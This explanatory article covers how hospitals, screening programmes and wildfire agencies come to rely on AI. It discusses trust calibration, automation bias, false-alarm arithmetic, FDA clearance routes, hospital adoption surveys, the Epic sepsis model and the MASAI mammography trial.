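# How governments and companies come to rely on AI for medical diagnosis and disaster management

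## Trust, reliance and calibration

Hospitals, screening programmes, weather services and emergency agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for disease in medical images, forecast storms and spot hazards such as wildfires. This AI is mostly software that has learned from many past examples, such as scans with known diagnoses, to recognise a pattern or predict a value. An institution usually starts with a trial or a purchase. Some institutions come to find the work hard to do without the software, and researchers ask whether they have good reason to depend on it as much as they do.

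Many hospitals run AI software on the brain scans of patients who may be having a stroke. If it detects signs of a blocked large artery, it alerts the specialist on call, often before a radiologist has opened the scan, so the stroke team can turn to that patient first.

California's state firefighting agency, Cal Fire, uses software that scans images from about 1,300 cameras in the ALERTCalifornia network and alerts a command centre to any possible smoke plume, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026). Staff there check whether it is a wildfire, a controlled burn of farm waste or drifting fog, and then decide how many crews to send and whether to attack from the air.

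People who use AI for medical diagnosis or disaster management have to act partly on trust, because redoing all of the software's work first would take the time the software is meant to save.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, ships' bridges and factory control rooms. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that work on AI still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task under the conditions in which people use it. Trust calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness, either case by case or on average.

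Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance by placing them at different points in a sequence. Beliefs about a system, such as that it caught the last three cases, shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. A doctor may trust a tool but not use it because opening it takes longer than reading the scan. Another may doubt the tool and follow it anyway because it is four in the morning and there is nobody to ask.

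A questionnaire about trust and a record of what people did cannot substitute for each other. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier experiments and field studies, offers some evidence that when people report less trust in a system, their reliance on it does not consistently fall to match. Few of the studies measured reliance after a system's performance had got worse, so the synthesis is better evidence that a gap between trust and reliance exists than of its size. A hospital that surveys its staff after an AI error and finds that trust has dropped therefore cannot conclude that they have stopped following the tool.

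The economist Bernd Irlenbusch points out in his survey of experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), that judging calibration requires comparing how people use a system with evidence of how well it works. A radiologist who accepts 98% of a tool's suggestions may be too deferential or may have a very good tool. Irlenbusch uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty, a definition that is common among economists but often confuses people who read across fields.

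Ordinary users also have trouble keeping these concepts apart. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the regions that had most influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, and had great difficulty telling the three apart. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but the researchers never gave them the correct diagnoses, without which they could hardly have learned much about the system's accuracy. The study also collected only ratings, so it does not show how participants would act on a prediction about their own skin.

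### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms the field still uses. Misuse occurs when people stop monitoring automation, or let it bias their decisions, where it is wrong or has not been shown to work. Disuse occurs when people neglect or switch off automation that would have helped them.

Lee and See give industrial examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The ship example is more instructive for medicine, where a system's error can also go unnoticed for a long time.

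Lee and See argue that getting the overall level of trust right is not enough, and they add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right 95% of the time on sharp photographs and 70% of the time on blurred ones, and a doctor treats every result as about 85% reliable. On an even mix of photographs her trust is roughly right on average, but it is too low for every sharp photograph and too high for every blurred one. Specificity of trust (unrelated to the statistical term below) is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the system and a particular moment. The moment matters with fire cameras, for example, because the software is more likely to raise false alarms in some conditions than in others. In KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken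 West* (2026), the head of the camera company Pano AI says that in its early days the system mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for a fire. Dust can also look like smoke to the software, so a dispatcher with well-calibrated trust would believe an alert less readily on a windy afternoon in a dry valley than on a still morning.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a system into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use fits that intent). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Process is hard to judge with AI, because learned software rarely gives a doctor reasoning she can follow. Performance is a good basis for trust when results come back quickly, as when a weather service compares an AI hurricane forecast with the storm's actual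 track a few days later, but in much of diagnosis results come back slowly or not at all. Users are then left with purpose and reputation. Lee and See observe that people already trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's education and regulation. Similarly, a hospital may buy a tool because a regulator cleared it and a neighbouring hospital likes it.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust too widely. Judging whether someone trusted a system too much requires knowing whether the system was right, and they argue that for many real decisions there is no answer to that question. They give the example of a hiker who follows a correct recommendation to take the shorter of two paths, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, slips and injures their head. The advice was accurate,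 and the hiker's trust in it explains very little about what went wrong. Benk and Sokol list medical diagnosis among the fields where researchers have applied calibration without checking that it fits.

The objection holds for some of the decisions hospitals and emergency agencies make. No one can check, even afterwards, whether it was right to operate on a frail patient or to evacuate a town ahead of a hurricane that might turn. But a biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, and a crew can drive up a hill to see whether smoke came from a fire. Calibration is therefore workable for detection and forecasting, but much less so for deciding what to do next.

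### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes to it harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. A doctor might order a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it, or overlook a visible tumour because the software did not mark it.

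The usual safeguard, a human who checks each alert, protects only against errors of commission, in which people act on a false alert. A dispatcher in California can recognise fog in a flagged image, but never sees the image of real smoke that the software did not flag. Residents who still phone 911 protect the state against these errors of omission. A fire that the cameras miss grows until somebody notices it, so the agency can learn within minutes or hours that its system failed.

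Passers-by can't see and report a tumour that the software missed. It may be found at the next screening or when the patient falls ill, perhaps years later, and by then it can take a deliberate search of old scans to connect it with the software. An institution that reviews only its system's alerts will therefore tend to overestimate how well the system works, and in medicine this can continue for a long time.

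### When the institution relies

Institutional reliance is dependence built into an organisation's staffing, workflow, budget or rules, whatever its members think of the system. A hospital may therefore be unable to stop relying on a tool as quickly as one of its doctors can.

A hospital can depend on software that its doctors distrust. Suppose a hospital buys software that moves chest scans with suspected disease to the top of the reading list, then leaves two radiologists' posts unfilled because the urgent cases now get read in time. The remaining radiologists may think the software is poor, give it low marks in every survey and often overrule its findings. They still read scans in the order it sets, because there is no other order and there are too few of them to go back to the old way. Measuring reliance person by person would therefore understate how much the hospital depends on the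 software. Conversely, doctors can easily be fond of a tool that their hospital could drop tomorrow without changing a rota.

Parasuraman and Riley came close to describing institutional reliance with a further term, abuse, for cases where designers automate a function and managers introduce it without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They thought that abuse encourages misuse and disuse. The word is too harsh for institutional reliance in general, since a hospital may have thought carefully about its staff and have sound reasons to reorganise around a tool that works. But it correctly attributes the decision to managers rather than to the operator.

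The timing of managers' decisions also matters. Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit between first-order decisions (which path to take) and second-order decisions about how to decide (whose advice to take). People often make second-order decisions in advance to save effort later, and acting on an AI recommendation is one form of second-order decision, called delegation. An institution does most of this delegating when it buys the system. The people who sign the contract have not seen the patients or fires it will apply to, and most of them never will.

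Signs of institutional reliance are easier to observe than attitudes because researchers can find them without asking staff whether they trust a system. In a camera maker's announcement, published by SecurityInfoWatch as *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, Cal Fire's Phillip SeLegue says that all 21 of the agency's emergency command centres use ALERTCalifornia, and that they "no longer have to wait for a human" to identify a possible fire. Infobae puts the network's annual budget at up to $14 million, mostly from Cal Fire and large utilities.

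How much an institution hands over also varies. There are roughly four degrees of delegation:

- The AI informs. It supplies a measurement or a picture, and a person draws the conclusion, like a forecaster who looks at an AI model's storm track beside several others.
- The AI advises. It proposes an answer, such as "probable melanoma" or "probable smoke", which a person accepts or rejects.
- The AI sorts cases. Its output determines which cases people look at first, how closely, or whether they look at all. Stroke alerts do this, and so does software that helps a breast-screening programme choose which mammograms get one human reader and which get two.
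- The AI acts. Its output takes effect without anyone's approval, for example when a device that screens for diabetic eye disease issues a referral and no eye doctor has seen the images, or when a flood warning goes out to phones with no duty officer in between.

The official description of a system can understate how much people rely on it. Officially, the Californian software only advises staff, who confirm every alert. But according to Infobae, each camera site has two cameras, one of which rotates fully every two minutes and takes six frames per rotation. If half of the 1,300 cameras are of this kind, they produce nearly 2,000 frames a minute. No command centre could look at them all, so the software also selects the few that a person will see. This makes errors of omission more likely, and requiring a person to approve every alert does not prevent them.

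### Why most alarms can be false

Three quantities describe how well a system detects something. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true. Developers usually advertise sensitivity and specificity, but a person who faces an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which depends as well on prevalence, the share of all cases in which the condition is present:

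positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A test that most people would call accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. Suppose a disease has a prevalence of 0.5%, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 100,000 people, 500 have the disease, and the test flags 450 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,500 healthy people, or 4,975. Of the 5,425 alarms, only 450, or about 8%, are true.

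Raising sensitivity to 100%, so that the test caught all 500 patients, would increase the share of alarms that are correct only to 9%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase it to 31%. Prevalence matters most: in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, two out of three of the original test's alarms would be correct. The same software can therefore deserve considerable confidence in the clinic and very little in a screening programme for the general public.

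Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) report that dangerous conditions are usually so rare that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds give mostly false warnings, and that operators often respond to warnings slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who ignore how common the condition is (the base rate) when they trade off false alarms against misses.

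Although nearly all the alarms in the worked example are false, the test is rarely wrong about the people it doesn't flag. Only 50 of the 94,575 unflagged people are ill, about one in 1,900. Someone who learns from daily experience alone will drift towards ignoring alarms and never checking unflagged cases, even though those 50 people are a tenth of all the patients the programme is meant to find.

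It is reasonable to doubt an alarm that has an 8% chance of being true, but usually a mistake to ignore it. Before the alarm the chance of disease was 0.5%, so the alarm has made it more than sixteen times as likely, which will often justify a second look if that takes little effort. At Pano AI, a person reviews every wildfire alert before the company sends it out, so false alarms take up a reviewer's time instead of a fire crew's. Its chief executive told KBIA that "the last thing you want is false alarms" in the middle of a fire season.

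The number of false alarms is harder to find out. SeLegue told KBIA that the Californian cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before any member of the public reported them. In the camera maker's announcement, he gives a total of 3,600 fires that year and says over half of the alerts came before any 911 call, which would make more than 1,800. The two statements may count different things. Infobae, citing The New York Times, reports that the AI has identified 51% of the state's fires first since 2023. All of these figures count fires found, but calculating a positive predictive value also requires the number of alerts caused by fog, dust or farm smoke. At nearly 2,000 frames a minute, software that judged each frame separately with a specificity of 99.9% would raise some 2,800 false flags a day, while the network helped with about ten fires a day. The real system presumably compares successive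 frames and does far better, but without a count of its false alarms, an outsider cannot tell how much to trust a single alert.

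## How hospitals adopt diagnostic AI

When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the supplier can say what it detects, but usually not how often it will be wrong about that hospital's patients, because nobody has measured that yet. In the United States, a company first gets permission to sell the software. A hospital then buys it and perhaps tests it on its own patients, engineers connect it to the patient record, and someone decides which results will set off an alert. Software can get through all of these steps without anyone noticing that it works poorly.

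### Clearance for sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats most software that helps to diagnose disease as a medical device, and a company needs its permission to sell one. Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes this review as comparative. High-risk devices need premarket approval instead, for which the company must show independently that the device is safe and effective. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate goes through a third route, De Novo.

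The average 510(k) submission is over 1,000 pages long, according to the FDA. For software that reads scans, the submission typically includes a test of sensitivity and specificity on stored images. But the agency asks for clinical data only "as appropriate", and the company does not have to show that patients do better when doctors use the tool, or that the tool will work at any particular hospital.

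The predicate, the earlier device with which a new one is compared, may itself be an AI tool. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes how the first product of its kind goes through De Novo and later products claim equivalence to it. The company Viz.ai took the De Novo route in 2018 with software that alerts specialists to a possible stroke, and competitors could then compare their own products with it. If nobody has measured whether the first product helps patients, comparing a second product with it cannot show whether the second one does.

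Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the devices. The list lags somewhat because the FDA adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision (FDA, *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*). It also counts products that companies may sell, which gives little indication of how many hospitals use them.

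Few of these products have been through a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time instead of going back through old records. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been assessed on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The search relied on trial registrations linked from the FDA's summaries and on a database of medical papers, so it could have missed trials that independent researchers ran later.

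Not every device needs a trial to test whether it benefits patients. Agreement with careful manual measurements can be enough to validate software that measures the volume of a heart chamber. But software that sets the order in which doctors read scans does need a trial, because it affects the care of everyone in the queue, and accuracy on stored images cannot show whether patients benefit.

Some software reaches wards without FDA review. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, lists them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let that professional review the basis for a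 recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Because the exemption depends on how the makers intend people to use the product, it does not automatically become a regulated device when doctors follow it without looking at the reasons.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now tolerate a tool that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA also gave examples of risk scores that it does not plan to regulate. Software whose advice calls for an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours, still counts as a device, so an alarm for a fast-moving illness should still need review. Models that hospitals build for their own use generally do not go through clearance.

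### What hospitals buy, and why

The fullest figures on hospitals' use of AI come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), Data Brief 80 from the US health department's technology policy office, ASTP. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. The figures are based on a yearly American Hospital Association survey, which a hospital's chief information officer usually fills in. About half of hospitals responded, and ASTP's analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that responded and those that did not.

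"Predictive AI" here includes more than diagnostic AI, such as billing and scheduling tools and older statistical scores that involve no machine learning. Still, over 90% of the hospitals that used predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or falls. The survey covered only models that show their output in the patient record or in an app opened from it, so it may have missed scan-reading software that runs on radiologists' own screens.

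Use and testing both varied widely by type of hospital. The last two columns of the table below cover only hospitals that used predictive AI and show the share that had evaluated all or most of their models on their own data.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 71% | 71% | 57% |
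| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Record system from the market leader | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Record system from another supplier | 50% | 52% | 45% |

The American Hospital Association (2026) kept its AI questions in this year's survey, so newer figures should follow. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports a market-research survey in which 75% of health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The survey covered only 120 systems and counted AI of any kind, so its results cannot be used to extend the government's series.

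Hospital managers mostly say they buy AI because they are short of staff and money. In a survey by the research firm KLAS, 3,370 people at 1,742 healthcare organisations named staffing, financial pressure and the need to show a return on investment as the main influences on how they used AI (TechTarget, *KLAS*). In imaging, they used it for stroke, mammography and heart scans, mainly to flag urgent findings and speed up reporting.

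In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, a radiologist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, says that he could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds before his employer introduced software that drafts reports, and that checking a draft now takes about 45 seconds. At those speeds, he could get through 80 X-rays an hour without a break, instead of 48. A hospital with hundreds of patients waiting has a reason to want the software whether or not it makes the reports more accurate.

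Hospitals' adoption of AI supports some of what their managers say. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports a study of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Adoption was higher at hospitals with heavier workloads relative to their staffing, and at those with the best operating margins. The hospitals that most need help may therefore not get it. However, the study covered note-taking software, and adoption of diagnostic tools may follow a different pattern.

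Hospitals probably have a stronger financial incentive to adopt AI for administration than for diagnosis. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, got 3% more insurance denials overturned by using AI to draft appeals, worth an estimated $12 million a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. An earlier diagnosis may save money for an insurer but not for the hospital. Insurers sometimes offset this by paying hospitals to use diagnostic AI. In 2020 Medicare, the federal scheme for older Americans, agreed to a temporary extra payment of up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's stroke software. The government survey is consistent with these incentives. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that applied it to billing rose from 36% to 61%, while the share that used it to recommend treatments rose by only two percentage points.

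The company that supplies a hospital's patient records system has a large advantage over other sellers. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records supplier, while 52% used models from another company and 50% had built some themselves. Hospitals with the leading supplier's records system were much more likely to use predictive AI. The brief does not name that supplier, but it is Epic. Epic's customers are also larger and richer on average, so bundling cannot explain the whole gap, but it makes the decision easier. A hospital that wants another company's model has to negotiate a contract, approve the security arrangements and build a connection, whereas a model from the records supplier may need little more than switching on.

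Hospitals may also copy one another. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued in 1983 that organisations imitate their peers when they cannot judge for themselves what works, and a hospital choosing diagnostic software is often in that position. There is little direct evidence of imitation in AI purchases, but clearer evidence that a few people often decide for many hospitals. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the recent growth to decisions by whole hospital systems. If a chain of 40 hospitals adopts a model, the survey can record a single decision as 40 adoptions. A buyer who is reassured by the number of hospitals using a product may therefore overestimate how many people have examined it.

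### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Local evaluation matters because a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to another. At a new hospital, the patients may be older or sicker, doctors may order different tests, and the disease may be rarer, which lowers the share of alarms that are true. Hospitals often check accuracy with a silent trial, in which they run the software on current patients, hide the results from staff, and after some months compare them with what happened to the patients.

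Two estimates of how many hospitals do such testing seem to disagree. Nong and colleagues, in a *Health Affairs* study published in January 2025, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, for example whether false alarms were more common among patients of one race. Chang and colleagues later reported 82% and 74%, but the difference does not necessarily mean that testing became much more common.

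Most of the difference comes from different definitions of testing. Nong and colleagues used the 2023 survey, while the higher figures are for 2024 and count any hospital that tested even a few of its models. When Chang and colleagues count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, they get 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023, almost the same as in the *Health Affairs* study. The remaining two points could easily come from how the studies weighted responses or handled missing answers.

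By this stricter measure, the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose to 71% in a year, and the share testing for bias rose to 57%. The share that tested at least one model hardly changed, so the improvement came mostly from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more.

In 2024, 15% of the hospitals surveyed answered "don't know" when asked about testing for accuracy. Another 82% had tested something, so only about 3% said they had tested nothing. The person answering is supposed to know the most about the hospital's information technology. If that person cannot say whether anyone has checked the models, the doctors who receive the results probably cannot either. A "yes" means only that a test took place, because the survey did not ask how well the models performed or whether a hospital had dropped one as a result.

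### Connection and default settings

A predictive model needs the right data at the right time. A hospital may store a blood test under a different name from the one the model is set up to read, or nurses may enter temperatures two hours after taking them. Engineers have to match each input to a field in the record and check that it arrives early enough to be useful. For software that reads scans, they set up a link that sends each image to the program and returns the result to the radiologist's worklist. Mistakes in setting up these connections can make a good model inaccurate, which is another reason to test it in the hospital where it will be used.

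Someone then has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients but produces more false alarms. Other settings determine whether the alert goes to a nurse or a doctor, whether it interrupts their work, and whether it repeats. Suppliers usually recommend settings, and a hospital that accepts them also accepts the supplier's view of how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more patient. But a ward with two nurses at night may not be able to respond to as many alerts as a ward with six.

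Staff often get little help understanding the AI tools they use. According to the *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026), 75% of clinicians lacked guidance on the AI tools in Epic's record system.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic built a model to predict sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculated a score every 15 minutes from data already in the patient's record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although Epic had not published a full account of how it worked and no independent group had published a large test of it.

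Wong and colleagues published a study of a sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Using definitions based on clinical data and diagnosis codes, they identified sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%) and compared the results with the model's scores.

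Researchers used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well Epic's sepsis score separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63.

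With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught, so the model flagged 38 stays for each patient it might have helped doctors treat sooner.

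Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Changing the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Raising the AUC would have required a different model or retraining the same one on other data. A stronger objection is that the study covered a single health system, and that experts disagree about exactly when a patient has sepsis, so other definitions would have given somewhat different results.

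In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. It also made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Such an order usually means a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to it can look accurate while adding little to what the doctor already knows. Kamran and colleagues later found this kind of problem in Michigan's data on the original model. When they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than chance.

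An alert can be useful even when its predictions are weak. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis warnings in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. For 285 patients, staff saw the warnings and a pharmacist helped speed up treatment, while another 313 patients received standard care. The first group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the second, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial was small and could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the pharmacist's help. It suggests that hospitals should test what happens when staff use a tool, as well as how accurate the tool is.

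The hundreds of hospitals that adopted the model early had no such evidence for or against it. Michigan's researchers used ten months of records the hospital had already collected, and other large hospitals could have done the same before turning on the alerts.

### Chatbots the hospital has not approved

Clinicians can also start using AI that their hospital never bought. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians used AI in some way, including through tools their hospitals supplied (HIT Consultant, 2026). Wolters Kluwer Health asked more directly about unapproved use in a survey of more than 500 health professionals and administrators, published in January 2026. About 40% had come across unauthorised AI tools at work, nearly 20% had used one, and about 10% had used one in direct patient care. The company sells clinical reference software to hospitals, so it has a commercial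 interest in the problem, but respondents may have been reluctant to admit breaking their employer's rules.

Hospitals were slower to provide generative AI, the kind that writes text, themselves. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had it built into their patient record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A doctor with a difficult case and no approved tool could still open a public chatbot on her phone.

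In the Mint article, Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, described one way this can go wrong. He asked ChatGPT for published cases of patients who had a defibrillator implanted a few days after heart surgery. It cited reports in medical journals that supposedly showed the procedure was safe, but a colleague who looked for them found that they did not exist. Friedman still uses the chatbot for medical questions but now opens the references and reads at least the abstracts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the reporters that its newer models give much more accurate health information.

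Newer models may well make such errors less often, but a hospital cannot measure whether they do if it does not know they are in use. It has no record of the questions or answers, so it cannot trace a wrong diagnosis back to a chatbot. It also cannot rely on a regulator having reviewed the chatbot first, since according to Mesko the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI or large language models by September 2026. A chatbot that answers questions about any disease is also hard to compare with a predicate. In August 2026 the FDA put forward for discussion a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on how doctors train, according to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but the agency has not made this a policy.

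A ban would probably make some of this use harder to detect. A hospital that offers an approved chatbot can at least keep a log and check a sample of the answers.

### How fast to adopt

People who want hospitals to move faster point out that delay harms patients too. The FDA argues that stricter review than a device's risk warrants would raise costs and keep useful devices from patients. It also notes that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices face a serious or moderate recall in a year. That rate is less reassuring for AI than for a pump that breaks, because a recall depends on someone noticing a fault, and missed diagnoses often go unnoticed. Staff shortages are a stronger argument for moving faster. If no radiologist will look at a scan until morning, even a mediocre tool that moves the worst cases forward may do some good overnight. Doug King, Northwestern's chief digital officer, told the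 Wall Street Journal that technology is "one of the only levers we have to pull", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

*Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that senior doctors and nurses at large health systems think spending on AI is outpacing strategy, and some want more restraint. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, October 2026), several technology chiefs, including those of Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, explain which uses of AI they still refuse.

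The case for caution is strongest when a hospital could easily test a tool but has not. A silent trial delays the benefits by a few months, but it can prevent years of alerts that staff learn to ignore. Requiring a large outcome trial before any hospital uses any tool makes less sense, because the tool may be out of date before the trial ends. How much testing is reasonable depends on what the tool does. An error in a draft appeal letter costs the hospital money, while a tool that puts a patient at the bottom of the reading list can delay treatment she needs within the hour.

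Small hospitals have a harder time testing models because they see fewer cases and lack staff. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would see about 70 cases. If a model caught a third of them in a year-long silent trial, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. This may partly explain why only 41% of independent hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in a larger system. Several small hospitals with similar patients could pool their cases and get a usable estimate in months.

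## How cancer screening programmes share the reading with AI

A breast-screening programme X-rays tens of thousands of healthy women a year, many more than a small hospital does, and it X-rays them all in the same way. A cancer registry later records which of them were diagnosed with cancer. Researchers have therefore been able to test mammogram-reading AI more thoroughly than most other diagnostic software, in studies large enough to count the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

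### Double reading

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Sweden, radiologists read 1,000 women's images twice to find about five cancers.

Double reading, in which two readers check each scan, found only about 70% of breast cancers in Germany between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists to sustain it.

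AI can enter this arrangement in four ways:

- As an extra reader. Two radiologists read as before, and the software can send a case to the consensus meeting that both of them had passed. This adds work, but a cancer that the software overlooks is no more likely to slip through than it was before.
- As a replacement for the second reader. One radiologist and the software each read every mammogram.
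- As a sorter. The software scores each mammogram for risk, and only the high-risk ones get two radiologists.
- Alone. No radiologist looks at mammograms that the software considers normal.

The more human reading a programme gives up, the more it depends on the software not to miss cancers. A programme that uses AI to sort images still has one radiologist look at every image, though that radiologist may know the software has rated it low-risk.

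### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of AI for sorting mammograms is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Half the women had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

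With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control group. They recalled 83 more women, but nearly all the additional recalls were cancer, so the number of false positives was almost the same (772 with AI and 765 without). Radiologists using AI did 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial used their own judgement alongside the software. They had instructions to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. The researchers did try to influence the radiologists by showing them each score as they read. They hoped that this "beneficial bias" would make the radiologists slower to recall low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. The researchers were using a mild form of automation bias,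 which helps only while the scores are right about the women being screened.

The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the software as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. Chance could also explain the difference.

### Cancers found between screenings

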